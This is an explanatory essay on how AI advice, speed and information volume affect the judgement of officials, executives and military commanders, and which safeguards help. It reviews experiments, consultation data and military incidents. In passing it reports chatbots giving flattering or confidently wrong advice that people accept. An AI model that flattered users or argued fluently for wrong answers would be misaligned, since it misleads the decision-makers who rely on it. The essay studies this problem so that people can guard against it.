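If officials defer to AI because it seems objective, they should be more likely to follow advice from an algorithm than the same advice from a human expert. In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022) tested this in the Netherlands before chatbots were common. They asked people to imagine sitting on a school's board and having to let one of three new teachers go.

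For each teacher, participants saw a short written evaluation from a personnel officer and a score from 1 to 10 that predicted the teacher's performance. The researchers told some participants that the score came from an algorithm and others that it came from consultants. The score and the written evaluations always conflicted, because the teacher with the lowest score never had the worst evaluation. The table shows how many participants followed the score and dismissed the lowest-scoring teacher.

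| Date | Participants | Followed the algorithm | Followed the consultants |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2020 | 605 members of the public | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| March 2020 | 904 members of the public | 10.8% | 9.5% |
| February 2021 | 1,345 civil servants | 4.8% | 8.6% |

Neither group of the public was clearly more likely to follow the algorithm than to follow the consultants, and the civil servants were less likely to. All the civil servants faced a harder conflict, in which the teacher with the lowest score had the best written evaluation, so their lower figures don't show that they were more independent than the public.

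Following the score less often wasn't necessarily better judgement either. The researchers told participants that the score had predicted teachers' performance with 95% accuracy. If that were true, a board that ignored the score in favour of one colleague's opinion might often have dismissed the wrong teacher. The experiments had no right answer, so they can show whether people preferred a human source but not whether they relied on either source appropriately.

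The second experiment also tested whether people follow advice more readily when it fits a stereotype. When the lowest-scoring teacher had a Moroccan surname, 12.3% of participants of Dutch descent followed the score, compared with 8.6% when the teacher had a typical Dutch surname. The effect was similar whether the score came from the algorithm or the consultants, and it was only just statistically significant on a one-sided test.

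The finding didn't replicate among the civil servants, who were less likely to dismiss the lowest-scoring teacher if the surname was Moroccan (5.0%) than if it was Dutch (8.3%). Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the Dutch childcare benefits scandal probably explains the reversal. The tax authority had used an algorithm that treated nationality as a sign of risk to select benefit claims for checking, and officials wrongly accused many families of fraud. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021, a few weeks before the civil servants took the survey.

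About a third of the civil servants mentioned the scandal when the researchers asked for an example of public bodies using algorithms. Among the 498 who hadn't known that public bodies used algorithms, 6.9% followed the algorithm and 8.8% followed the consultants, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This fits the researchers' explanation, although some civil servants may just have wanted to look fair in a survey by a panel with government links.

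If the explanation is right, officials' trust in AI depends partly on recent news. Australian officials, for example, may have become warier after the Medicare breach and could relax again after a few quiet years. A single measurement of officials' trust would therefore go out of date quickly, and these measurements are more than five years old.

The aircraft experiments also found no general preference for AI over people. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, people switched their answers most often on the advice of a well-tested human analyst, but preferred the algorithm when the adviser was still in testing. The cadets' choices did not clearly depend on whether the adviser was an algorithm or a person.

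A bare score or a one-word label is very different from a chatbot, though. It is easy to prefer a personnel officer's comments to an unexplained 4 out of 10, but a chatbot would give reasons for the 4 and could answer the board's objections. Shaw and Nave's chatbot explained its answers, and people who consulted it usually accepted them even when they were wrong. So the Dutch results are some evidence that civil servants don't defer to advice just because it is labelled as an algorithm's, but they don't show how civil servants respond to a fluent argument.

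### Whether AI makes experienced people surer of themselves

Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders (2025), in *Research: Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions*, compared ChatGPT with executives' usual source of advice, their colleagues. Nearly 300 managers and executives took part. *AI made executives worse at stock picking* (Çelebi, 2025) reports that each participant looked at a recent chart of the share price of Nvidia, the AI chipmaker, and privately forecast what the price would be in a month. The researchers then randomly assigned some to discuss the question in small groups and the rest to consult ChatGPT without talking to one another. Everyone then made a second forecast.

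The ChatGPT users raised their forecasts by $5.11 on average, while those who talked to colleagues lowered theirs by $2.20. A month later, it turned out that consulting ChatGPT had made forecasts less accurate and talking to colleagues had made them more accurate.

The almost 300 forecasts were all judged against the same price on the same day, so they were effectively a single test of accuracy. The two groups had started with similar forecasts. If their starting averages had been identical, the ChatGPT group's second average would have been closer to the actual price whenever that price was more than about $1.46 above the starting average. Nvidia's shares can easily move further than that in a day. In a better month for the company, the same advice could have made the ChatGPT users' forecasts more accurate than their colleagues'.

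There is better evidence that the advice itself was biased. *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?* (2024) tested GPT-4 on 9,959 cases, each giving one company's returns up to a particular month, and found that its forecasts for the next month were generally too optimistic. A later version of the paper (Chen, Green and colleagues, 2025) found that language models' forecasts extend recent trends, although individual shares' returns tend to reverse over short periods. Nvidia's price had been climbing steeply, so a model that extends trends would probably have forecast too high a return for it.

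The executives may not have trusted ChatGPT more than they trusted their colleagues. In the Dutch and West Point experiments, the algorithm and the human adviser gave equivalent advice, so only the label differed. ChatGPT and the executives' colleagues probably said different things about Nvidia, so the executives could have made very different forecasts even if they gave equal weight to either source.

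Executives were more likely to forecast the share price with decimals, such as $142.37 instead of $142, after consulting ChatGPT, and less likely to after talking to colleagues. The researchers treat the decimals as false precision and therefore a sign of overconfidence, a measure that doesn't depend on what happened to the share price. It's reasonable but crude, because an executive might have copied a figure from the chatbot without feeling any surer of it.

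It would have been better to ask each executive for a range they were 80% sure would contain the price. Executives already make such ranges too narrow without AI. *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?* cites surveys in which market returns fell inside executives' 80% ranges only 36% of the time. GPT-4's ranges were also too narrow, but much less so. An executive who adopted the model's range might therefore have become better calibrated, even though adopting its central forecast made them too optimistic.

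The experiment had no group that forecast twice without help, and no members of the public to compare with the executives. It shows that management experience doesn't reliably protect people from bad advice, but not whether executives are easier or harder to mislead than anyone else. ChatGPT also lacked current market data, which many chatbots can now look up. Parra-Moyano and colleagues sensibly recommend using AI first and then debating its answer with peers, but neither group in their experiment did both.

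### What transfers to people who hold power

The finding on overconfidence transfers best to officials, because researchers have measured overconfidence in them directly and found about as much as in the public. Since officials already start out too confident, a tool that raises people's confidence more than their accuracy, as Shaw and Nave's chatbot did, is likely to harm them too.

We can also be fairly confident that wrong advice will mislead some trained people, but the rate is very uncertain. People who consulted Shaw and Nave's chatbot followed its wrong advice about 80% of the time, while the rough figure of 11% for cadets would suggest that officers are rarely misled.

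The two tasks are too different for the gap to measure the effect of military training. The chatbot's wrong answers were tempting and came with explanations, whereas the cadets got a one-word label that they could check against a picture. A minister who asks a chatbot why a tax is raising less than expected is in a situation closer to the chatbot task.

Sycophancy may affect politicians differently from the public. Participants in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment seem to have benefited from points that even a flattering chatbot raised. But a politician might skip the points against a flagship policy, much as Danish councillors misread unwelcome figures. Researchers could test this by repeating the experiment with legislators, using bills they have already voted on.

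The West Point experiment also measured only half of automation bias. Participants always received advice before they could revise an answer, so Kahn and colleagues couldn't test whether people miss a problem when the system gives no warning. That could matter more for leaders than for cadets. Kahn and colleagues cite research showing that people blame harmful inaction less than equally harmful action, so a leader who did nothing because the system gave no warning might expect to be forgiven.

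Accountability could make leaders either more or less critical of AI advice. An official who expects a public inquiry may check the advice more carefully, or may follow it because "the system recommended it" is easier to defend than a hunch. Organisations can also limit individual judgement. If a military's procedures require staff to trust a system more than its accuracy warrants, even an officer with excellent judgement may have to follow bad advice. Kahn and colleagues suggest studying this with teams in a laboratory.

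A crisis simulation could test several of these things together. Teams of experienced officials, each led by a senior person, would work on the same fictional emergency. Half the teams would get a briefing from an AI system and half from a human analyst, and both briefings would contain the same error. Researchers could record who noticed the error, who mentioned it and what the leader did.

Such a simulation would need many people, because each team produces only one decision. Suppose the error shaped the final decision in 50% of the teams with AI and 30% of the others. With 240 officials in 40 teams of six, researchers would have only about a one in four chance of detecting that difference. They would need roughly 1,100 officials for an 80% chance. The four defence colleges in the overconfidence study recruited more people than that by making the survey part of their courses and giving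 each student personal feedback. But their students are mostly colonels and civilian officials, so testing them would not directly show how the cabinet ministers who take advice from such people respond to AI.

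## What speed and volume do to judgement

In a period of rapid change, leaders often have more to read for each decision and less time to make it, and each pressure makes the other worse. A minister with two hours for eight papers can spend 15 minutes on each. If there are twice as many papers and each is twice as long, the minister has a quarter as much time per page. AI can add to both pressures, because it speeds up events and lets anyone produce a long document in seconds, but it can also read the papers for the minister.

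### What stress and haste do to decisions

People under stress tend to decide too soon. In a 1987 experiment by the psychologist Giora Keinan, students who expected electric shocks often answered before looking at all the options and went through them less systematically than students who expected none. The average harm seems to be modest, though. In 2016 Katrin Starcke and Matthias Brand combined 32 studies of choices under uncertainty and found that stress made people take more risks and choose slightly worse, by about 0.17 standard deviations.

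Organisations may react similarly. Barry Staw, Lance Sandelands and Jane Dutton argued in 1981 that a threatened organisation considers less information, falls back on familiar routines and moves decisions to the top. They thought this could work well when the threat resembles earlier ones, but badly when the threat is new.

Evidence from real crises is suggestive but thin. In 1977 Peter Suedfeld and Philip Tetlock scored the messages of leaders and diplomats in five crises by how many perspectives the writers recognised and connected. The scores were lower in 1914 and before the Korean War than in three crises that ended without war, including the Cuban missile crisis. But leaders who have already decided to fight may write more bluntly, so simple thinking could be a result of the decision rather than a cause.

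In the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy had six days between learning about the Soviet missiles and announcing a blockade. On the first day, he and most of his advisers leaned towards an air strike. Kennedy later said they would probably have chosen less prudently if they had had to act within 24 hours.

Some people decide well in seconds. The psychologist Gary Klein interviewed experienced fire commanders in the 1980s and found that they recognised the kind of fire they were facing and knew what usually worked, so they seldom compared options. Klein and Daniel Kahneman, who disagreed about much else, concluded in 2009 that people can trust this sort of intuition only if situations follow regular patterns and they have had enough practice and feedback to learn those patterns. In a period of rapid change, leaders have to make more fast judgements, and these become less reliable because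 fewer situations follow regular patterns.

### Whether extra information makes decisions worse

Many writers on information overload claim that decisions improve with more information up to a point and then get worse. This pattern resembles an older one for stress, which goes back to a 1908 experiment. Robert Yerkes and John Dodson found that mice learned a difficult task fastest when the electric shocks for mistakes were moderate. In the 1960s Harold Schroder, Michael Driver and Siegfried Streufert proposed a similar pattern for how people process information.

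The evidence that accuracy falls is weaker than the curve's popularity suggests. In a 1974 study, Jacob Jacoby and colleagues asked people to choose between brands of detergent, varying the number of brands and the number of facts about each. They concluded that too much information led to worse choices. Edward Russo replied that adding brands makes a correct guess less likely, since a person who guesses is right one time in four with four brands but only one time in 12 with 12. After allowing for this, he found that more information had helped. In 2010 Benjamin Scheibehenne and colleagues combined the results of 50 experiments on whether people suffer from having too many options. The average effect was close to zero, although it varied a lot between experiments.

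Overconfidence is a better-founded worry. In the 1970s Paul Slovic gave eight experienced racing handicappers 5, 10, 20 or 40 facts about the horses in past races. On average, their predictions were no more accurate with 40 facts than with 5, but they became steadily more confident. Eight people is a tiny sample, but Stuart Oskamp had found much the same in 1965 with psychologists who read a patient's case history in stages. A minister who asks a chatbot for another ten pages may likewise become more confident but no more likely to be right.

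Extra information can reduce accuracy when people can't tell which parts to ignore. An office with time to read ten reports might receive exactly ten useful ones and read them all. If 90 useless reports also arrive and nobody can tell which are useful, the ten it reads will include only one useful report on average.

An AI filter could then help a great deal. If it kept nine of the useful reports and nine of the useless ones, the office would read ten of those 18, and five of them would be useful on average. That is much better than one, but only half as many useful reports as the office read before the flood. If AI also wrote the 90 useless reports, the filter would undo only part of the harm AI had caused.

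### AI advice with 30 seconds to decide

Shaw and Nave's second experiment tested how time pressure affects people using a chatbot. Its 485 participants got the same kind of problems and unreliable chatbot as in the first experiment, but had no chatbot for one randomly placed question. The researchers gave 228 of them 30 seconds per question and set no time limit for the rest.

The table compares everyone's accuracy on the question without the chatbot to the scores of 315 frequent users, who opened the chatbot at least twice.

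| | No time limit | 30-second limit |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone, without the chatbot | 46.9% | 32.6% |
| Frequent users, when the chatbot was right | 80.0% | 71.3% |
| Frequent users, when the chatbot was wrong | 20.4% | 12.1% |
| Share of right advice needed to break even | 44% | 35% |

The last row uses the same method as the earlier break-even calculation. Under the limit, frequent users do better than unaided people if 0.713*p* + 0.121(1 − *p*) is more than 0.326, which is true when *p* is above about 35%. The break-even point fell because unaided people did so much worse. The limit also made frequent users less accurate, whether the chatbot was right or wrong.

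These figures imply that, with a chatbot that is right 90% of the time, frequent users would outscore unaided people by 27 points without the time limit and by 33 points with it. People in a hurry therefore have more reason to consult AI, even though they are less likely to get the right answer when the AI is wrong.

The comparison isn't clean because the frequent users selected themselves. They trusted AI more than other participants did and enjoyed hard thinking less, and they may have been worse at these problems to begin with. People who opened the chatbot once or never scored 51.5% without the limit and 34.0% with it. If they would have scored the same on the question without the chatbot, and were equally common in both groups, the frequent users' unaided accuracy would have been about 44% without the limit and 32% with it. The break-even point would then fall less, from about 40% to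 about 33%.

The researchers also counted running out of time as a wrong answer. Typing a question and reading the reply takes up much of the 30 seconds, so some people may have failed to finish rather than reasoned badly. With the limit, people who consulted the chatbot followed right advice less often (67.4% of the time, down from 80.3%) but followed wrong advice almost as often (72.3%, down from 74.6%). Haste may have made them worse at telling good advice from bad, but this difference could be due to chance.

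### How a queue puts an office under pressure

Time pressure in a minister's office comes more often from work arriving almost as fast as staff can finish it than from a 30-second deadline, which is rare.

As an illustration, take an office that decides cases one at a time and can decide ten a week on average. In the simplest standard model of a queue, where cases arrive at random and some take much longer than others, the average time from arrival to decision is

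time = 1 ÷ (capacity − arrivals)

| Cases arriving each week | Average time to a decision | Average number of open cases |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | Half a week | 4 |
| 9 | 1 week | 9 |
| 9.5 | 2 weeks | 19 |
| 9.9 | 10 weeks | 99 |

When arrivals rise from 8 to 9.5 cases a week, an increase of only 19%, people wait four times as long. If 10 or more cases arrive each week, the backlog keeps growing.

The office still spends half a working day on each case, so the queue alone doesn't make its decisions worse. The risk is that managers will try to shorten the queue by hurrying. With 9.5 arrivals a week, the office could get turnaround back to half a week by deciding 11.5 cases a week, which means spending 13% less time on each. That will look worthwhile, because a backlog is much easier to see than a slightly worse decision.

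AI that helps people write submissions, but doesn't help the office judge them, can lengthen the queue by increasing the number of submissions or by making each one take longer to read. If longer submissions cut the office's capacity from 10 cases a week to 8.5 while arrivals stay at eight, the average time also rises to two weeks. But if AI let the office decide 12 cases a week as carefully as before, 9.5 cases could arrive each week and the average time would still be less than half a week.

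### Flooded offices and the tools that read for them

British public bodies seem to be experiencing growth in both the length and the number of submissions. The head of an association of council lawyers told the Guardian that complaints to councils used to run to about two pages and are now mostly around ten times as long. Media Drum World's *AI clog* (2026), which summarises the Guardian's report, also reports that employment tribunals received 14,000 new claims from individuals between April and June, 28% more than a year earlier. The tribunals concluded fewer cases than before, and 70,000 were open at the end of June. A 28% rise would take the illustrative office from 8 cases a week to 10.2, more than it could ever clear. The tribunal figures don't show how much of the increase came from AI, and redundancies or changes in the law could also have contributed.

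*Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) looked for such surges in 2,288 services across 12 countries. It found 84 cases in which officials or a reputable outside source attributed a surge to AI. About 90% of the cases involved longer or more complex requests, and 60% involved more requests. Some letters to German social courts ran to more than 4,000 pages.

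The researchers don't claim to have shown that AI caused the surges, some of which began before ChatGPT's release. They may also have missed many cases, because officials can recognise a chatbot's prose in a letter but not in a form with short boxes. The strain so far has been moderate. Some of the extra work is welcome, since AI lets people claim what the law already entitles them to, and hearing more valid claims may slow a court down without making its judgements worse.

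Governments are using AI to read what people send them. The British tool Consult sorted the responses to the government's water review into themes in about two hours, at a cost of £240, and experts then spent 22 hours checking the results. The UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers' money and delivers greater government efficiency* also reports that Consult agreed with at least one of two groups of human experts almost 83% of the time, while the groups agreed with each other only 55% of the time.

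That comparison favours Consult, because it is easier to match at least one of two groups than to match a particular one. A third human group that agreed with each of the others 55% of the time could agree with at least one of them up to 78% of the time. The government's other measure, the F1 score, is fairer. It runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a reviewer misses themes or adds wrong ones. Consult scored 0.79 against one group and 0.82 against the other, while the two groups scored 0.74 against each other. So Consult sorted responses about as well as people did, and perhaps slightly better.

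Sorting is only part of judging a consultation, however. The Independent Water Commission (2025) received 50,114 responses, and 48,345 of them (96%) came through four campaigns. One campaign's 970 responses all followed the same template. Policy experts individually read the long submissions from water companies, regulators and other organisations. This division of labour is sensible because a count of themes shows what many people care about, while a single engineer may have noticed a problem that nobody else mentioned. Spread evenly, the 22 hours of checking comes to about 1.6 seconds per response, so experts can't have checked each one for such a problem.

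Counts can also mislead if many responses aren't from real people. In 2023 the British government received 118,756 responses to a consultation on smoking and vaping, and officials identified 90,835 as coming from bots. Almost all the bots opposed restrictions on disposable vapes, according to the University of Bath's *Study documents attempt at large-scale bot interference in a public health consultation* (2026). About 80% of valid respondents supported the restrictions. If they all answered that question, including the bots would have reduced apparent support to about 19%.

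IBTimes UK's *AI Bots Made Up 76% Of Responses* describes how officials caught the bots because the responses came from a few internet addresses and repeated the same wording. A current chatbot could easily have worded each one differently. Schmitz told the journalist Chris Stokel-Walker that AI could quickly undermine the legitimacy of public consultations. Stokel-Walker's *Governments Are Using AI To Draft Legislation. What Could Possibly Go Wrong?* (2026) also describes how Italy's Senate uses AI to group similar amendments and flag possible attempts to delay a bill. Software like this can reduce a thousand amendments to a few dozen ideas, but senators still have to decide which are good.

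Scientists have a similar problem. In November 2026, STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, listed 1,665 submissions for its 2027 edition, about twice as many as usual. In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies*, its programme committee says AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. STOC now lets authors submit at most five papers, each with a video in which an author explains the work. ICLR, a machine-learning conference, limits authors to 20 papers, or one if they have never published at a major conference in the field.

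Feige (2026) notes in *A track system for handling submissions to competitive TCS conferences* that papers written almost entirely by AI increasingly match the quality of those at major conferences, and that AI can also make reviewing faster and better. Limiting the number of submissions may therefore keep out good work. Reviewers can check a proof, and can leave some of that work to Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, but no software can confirm that a minister has struck the right balance between water bills and clean rivers.

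AI is finding software flaws faster than before, so security teams in companies and governments have more of them to fix before attackers use them, and less time to test each fix. Microsoft fixed more than 1,200 flaws in November 2026, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026). An IT department with 480 staff hours a month could spend eight hours testing each of 60 fixes, but only 24 minutes testing each of 1,200.

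That month, outages hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, the US aviation regulator and the National Security Agency. Officials say they have no evidence that the outages were linked or that attackers caused them, according to *Tech outages are piling up. Could AI make them the new normal?* (2026), an Associated Press story in the Los Angeles Times. Microsoft said AI didn't cause its outage. However, Head Topics' *Recent Tech Outages Linked to Surge in Software Patches, Experts Say* reports that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, blamed the National Security Agency's outage on work to fix flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use.

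Hurrying can still be the right decision. If waiting a week to test a fix carries a 2% chance of an attack that costs £100 million, the expected cost of waiting is £2 million. If skipping the test carries a 5% chance of an outage that costs £10 million, the expected cost of hurrying is £500,000. If the chance of an attack were 0.2%, the expected cost of waiting would be £200,000, and waiting would be the better choice. An executive has to make this choice hundreds of times without knowing the real probabilities.

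### Military decisions made in minutes

Two military disasters show that people in a hurry can trust a machine too little or too much.

When the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, the captain had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire. His ship was also fighting Iranian gunboats. These details come from the US Navy's inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty. The ship's Aegis combat system showed that the aircraft was climbing, but some of the crew reported that it was descending towards them. The inquiry concluded that stress and a fixation on the expected attack may have led the crew to distort the data without realising it, and that the captain might not have fired if the system's data had been his only information.

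Aegis supplied readings that people had to interpret, so the crew didn't simply reject a correct identification, as Kahn and colleagues suggest they did. Aegis displayed altitude as a number, so the crew had to compare readings over time to see that the aircraft was climbing. A clearer display might have helped more than greater trust in the system.

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three people. Patriot's software had classified the Tornado as an enemy missile because of how it was flying. The British board of inquiry found that the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and that their training had focused on generic threats rather than recognising false alarms. It also found that the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had waited, because the aircraft's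 flight path was about to change.

A task force of the US Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot had operated largely automatically and that crews had learned to trust its software. Patriot's designers had expected heavy missile attacks, but its batteries engaged only nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. Even if the software had classified 99.9% of those sorties correctly and mistaken the rest for missiles, it would have raised 41 false alarms and nine real ones, so only 18% of its warnings would have been right.

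Telling crews to trust their systems more might have saved the airliner but would have made the Patriot errors more likely, and telling them to trust their systems less would have had the opposite effects. Both cases are famous because people died, so they don't show how often crews in similar situations got it right. But they suggest that a few minutes can be too short for people to notice they have misunderstood what a machine is showing them.

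The United States now uses AI to speed up earlier stages of such decisions. Its Maven Smart System combines data from many sources and helps staff identify targets. In the 2026 war against Iran, Maven reportedly got information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days, and helped American forces attack thousands of targets in a short time. Kahn and colleagues also cite an earlier report that an American unit of about 20 people using Maven could match a targeting team of more than 2,000 people from the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

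These reports are evidence of speed, but they don't show whether commanders judged each target more or less carefully. A commander who considers 20 targets in a ten-hour shift has half an hour for each. If Maven prepares the files faster and the number stays at 20, the commander can ask for more checks and still decide sooner. If the number rises to 200, the commander has only three minutes for each.

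The most important decision may also come much earlier. Early reports about Lavender, an AI system that Israel has used to recommend targets in Gaza, described staff as having only seconds to approve each one. Kahn and colleagues think those reports were probably wrong, and that the system's use reflected how much certainty commanders had decided to require. Commanders can set this threshold without time pressure. If they set it too low, giving staff more time to apply it will prevent only some of the mistakes.

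### Whether AI gives leaders more time

Forethought thinks AI could help leaders keep up with faster events, but warns that events could become too fast for people to understand, even with the best tools. The outcome depends partly on how much of decision-making AI can speed up.

An office might spend ten days on a decision, six on research and drafting and four on consultation, argument and approval. If AI cuts the first six days to one, the decision takes five days, and the office can keep up with events that come twice as fast, but not three times as fast. Even if AI reduced research and drafting to nothing, the remaining four days would limit the office to 2.5 times its old speed.

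The office could move even faster by using AI to shorten the other four days. Some of that time is wasted, such as time spent waiting for a committee that has nothing to add. But during much of it, ministers hear objections and change their minds, and the people who stand to lose from the decision get a say. Cutting that time would let the government keep up with events, but it would exercise less of its own judgement.

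Whether AI gives leaders more time to think also depends on who else is using it. A faster flood forecast gives a minister more time to decide on an evacuation, because forecasting doesn't change when the flood arrives. In a war or a trade dispute, the other side can use AI too. If each government takes half as long to respond to the other, both will have to make decisions twice as often, and neither will have gained any time to think. Kahn and colleagues report that the United States, China and Russia are all experimenting with AI in their command structures, which shortens the time between detecting a target and firing at it.

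Shaw and Nave's experiment gives some support to the more hopeful claim. Frequent users with 30 seconds and a chatbot that gave correct answers did far better than people with unlimited time and no chatbot. So AI can more than compensate for having less time on problems it can solve, but leaders still need time to notice when it fails.

AI is probably most useful when it helps leaders find problems sooner, as it might have done with OpenAI's unread email about the Medicare breach. That gives them more time for every later step without requiring them to think faster.

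A faster start can also remove a useful delay. Kennedy's advisers spent part of their six days waiting for more photographs and military plans. An AI system that produced both on the first morning could have given them five more days to find a better option, and might have suggested a blockade within the hour. It could also have produced a finished plan for an air strike while most of them still wanted to launch one.

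## Which safeguards protect judgement?

If a few quick habits could prevent most of the harm AI does to judgement, leaders could have the benefits expected under the improvement view without many of the dangers expected under the erosion and steering views. But if a good check takes more time than AI saved, leaders will have to choose between speed and safety, and busy officials will usually choose speed.

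### Pay and immediate feedback

In their third experiment, Shaw and Nave tested whether people would catch more of a chatbot's errors if they got bonuses for right answers and feedback on each one. They gave 450 people online the same kind of problems and chatbot as before. A randomly chosen 238 earned 20 cents and a chance in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and learned after every question whether they had been right. The other 212 got neither the bonuses nor the feedback.

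When people consulted the chatbot, pay and feedback raised the share of its wrong answers they rejected from 20.0% to 42.3%. They also followed its right answers slightly more often (92.2% of the time, up from 87.6%), so they hadn't simply become more distrustful of the chatbot. They still accepted more than half of its wrong answers.

| Share of problems people got right | No pay or feedback | Pay and feedback |
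|---|---|---|
| Without the chatbot | 42.4% | 64.2% |
| With access, when the chatbot was right | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| With access, when the chatbot was wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |
| Share of right advice needed to break even | 31% | 53% |

Pay and feedback improved people's answers overall, including on the one question they answered without the chatbot. But wrong advice left them about 19 percentage points below their unaided score, compared with 12 points for the others. The last row uses the earlier break-even method. People who are trying hard have less to gain from a chatbot, so it has to be right more often to be worth consulting.

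The experiment can't separate the effect of the money from the effect of the feedback. People also learned from the feedback that this chatbot was unreliable, whereas feedback on a very accurate one might lead people to check it less.

Leaders rarely get feedback like this. A minister who licenses driverless lorries may wait two years to learn whether crashes rose, and will never learn what would have happened without the licence. Officials who decide thousands of similar cases often don't get such feedback either. *An inspection of asylum casework* (Tuckett, 2026), a report by Britain's borders inspector, found that Home Office staff who decided asylum claims were not regularly told what tribunals had found about the quality of their decisions. These staff typically left after about 11 months, so many would have gone before they could learn from an appeal. About 84% of survey respondents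 thought senior managers put quantity before quality.

A department could create some of the missing feedback. Airports insert fake images of weapons into X-ray scans of luggage and tell screeners at once whether they spotted them. Managers could similarly plant errors in a few AI summaries, tell readers which errors they missed, and correct the summaries before anyone acted on them. This would take little staff time, although readers might learn to spot the planted errors better than the real ones.

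### Deciding before seeing the advice

Another approach is cognitive forcing, which makes people think before they can accept a system's answer. In 2021 Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested three versions with 199 people who were choosing how to cut the carbohydrates in a meal. Some had to decide before they saw the AI's advice, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked. These designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing the advice and an explanation straight away. But people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that helped most, so officials will probably switch such a feature off if they can.

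Making a judgement before seeing the AI's advice may add little time. In a 2022 study by Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues, 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with AI help, and those who had to record their own reading first took no longer than the others. They agreed with the AI less often, whether or not it was right. They were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI.

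An experiment by Jessica Bo, Sophia Wan and Ashton Anderson, published in 2025, found a similar trade-off. Its 400 participants answered each question alone before seeing a chatbot's advice. The researchers tested several ways of making people more careful, such as adding a disclaimer or highlighting where the chatbot was uncertain. These reduced over-reliance but generally didn't improve appropriate reliance, which requires people to accept good advice as well as reject bad advice.

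Research from 2026 suggests that what people do after forming a view matters a great deal. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants stated a leaning first and still seem to have benefited from the chatbot's points, while the few people in Ming's pilot who used AI to check their own guesses did badly. A minister could therefore write down a provisional view and what would change it, then ask the AI what is wrong with that view rather than whether it is right. This takes about five minutes. The minister should probably keep the note private, because staff who know the minister's view have a reason to agree with it.

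### Answers that are easy to check

An explanation can make an answer more convincing without making it easier to check. In a 2025 experiment with 308 people, Sunnie Kim and colleagues found that explanations made people rely more on a chatbot's answers, both right and wrong. When the chatbot gave sources, people relied less on its wrong answers. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues found in a 2023 study of 731 people solving mazes with a simulated AI system that explanations reduced over-reliance when they made checking the AI's answer much easier than solving the maze.

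When an AI summary gives a figure, the page number of its source is more useful to an official than three fluent paragraphs on why the figure is plausible. Checking the source might take five minutes. But references don't help the official find what the summary left out.

Officials can find some of the omissions in an AI summary by reading a sample of the original material. Suppose a chatbot summarises 40 reports and an official reads five of them, chosen at random. If the summary dropped an important point from eight reports, the official has about a 69% chance of reading at least one of those eight. If it dropped a decisive point from only one report, the chance of reading that report is 12.5%. Sampling is therefore a good way to discover that a tool regularly leaves out important points, but it will probably miss a single omission that could change a particular decision.

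### Other framings and other people

Because chatbots' answers can change with the wording of a question, the obvious safeguard is to ask it in several ways. AlgorithmWatch supports this approach, which is recommended in German federal guidelines and a guide from Cambridge's Bennett School of Public Policy. Its tests didn't examine whether officials give better advice when they try several prompts. The best evidence that they might is Okumura's finding that models asked to reconsider cause and effect usually mentioned the caution they had first left out.

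An official could ask an AI model a question neutrally, then ask it from the point of view of someone who would lose from the policy, and finally ask what evidence would show that the recommendation is wrong. This might take 15 minutes. If the answers conflict, the official knows that the evidence is less settled than any one of them suggested. The official learns less if the answers agree, because one model can repeat the same mistake in all three.

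Asking an AI the same question with several framings is a safeguard that also makes it easier for officials to select the answer they want. If each framing has a 30% chance of supporting what the minister wants, an official who tries five has about an 83% chance of getting at least one answer that does, assuming the answers are independent. So the official should choose the framings in advance and keep all the answers.

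A minister can ask a second adviser to argue the other side. Zhuoran Lu, Dakuo Wang and Ming Yin found in 2024 that always showing people a second opinion made them less likely to follow an AI system's wrong advice, but also less likely to follow its right advice. This happened whether the second opinion came from a person or another AI model. Suppose the first adviser is right in 90 cases out of 100, and the second talks the minister out of 10% of the right answers and 50% of the wrong ones. The minister loses nine right answers and gains five. At those rates, a second adviser improves accuracy only if the first is right less than about 83% of the time. It may still be worthwhile where following wrong advice does much more harm than rejecting right advice.

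People may also discount objections from someone who has been assigned to disagree. In 2001 Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found that someone who truly disagreed prompted more original thinking than an assigned devil's advocate. An AI model can produce objections in a minute, without a junior official having to risk their career by raising them. But if someone in the department really disagrees, half an hour with that person is probably more useful than the AI's objections.

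Talking to colleagues seems to have restrained the executives who forecast Nvidia's share price, but discussion works only if people bring different information to it. Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy McLeod combined 65 studies in 2012 and found that groups tend to discuss what everyone already knows. Groups were eight times less likely to find the best option when the decisive facts were scattered among members than when everyone had all the facts. If five officials have read the same AI summary, they have no new information to share with each other. If one of them spends the half hour before the meeting reading the original reports instead, the group might find what the summary missed.

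### What a "human in the loop" has to do

The safeguard governments promise most often is a "human in the loop", a person who reviews an AI system's output before it takes effect. AlgorithmWatch complains that official guidance usually requires this review without saying how to do it. Britain's AI Playbook, for example, tells officials to "review and validate AI outputs", but assumes that they can identify what the AI contributed. German federal guidelines call for human oversight but leave each authority to decide which steps can use AI without making results untraceable. AlgorithmWatch found similar gaps in documents from the European Commission and the EU's Court of Justice.

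As AlgorithmWatch points out, an official who skims a summary and approves it is technically in the loop. To stop a harmful error, the reviewer needs to see the original evidence, have time to read it, know enough to recognise a problem, be willing to raise it and have the power to reject the result. If each of these five conditions holds 90% of the time, independently of the others, the review will work only 59% of the time.

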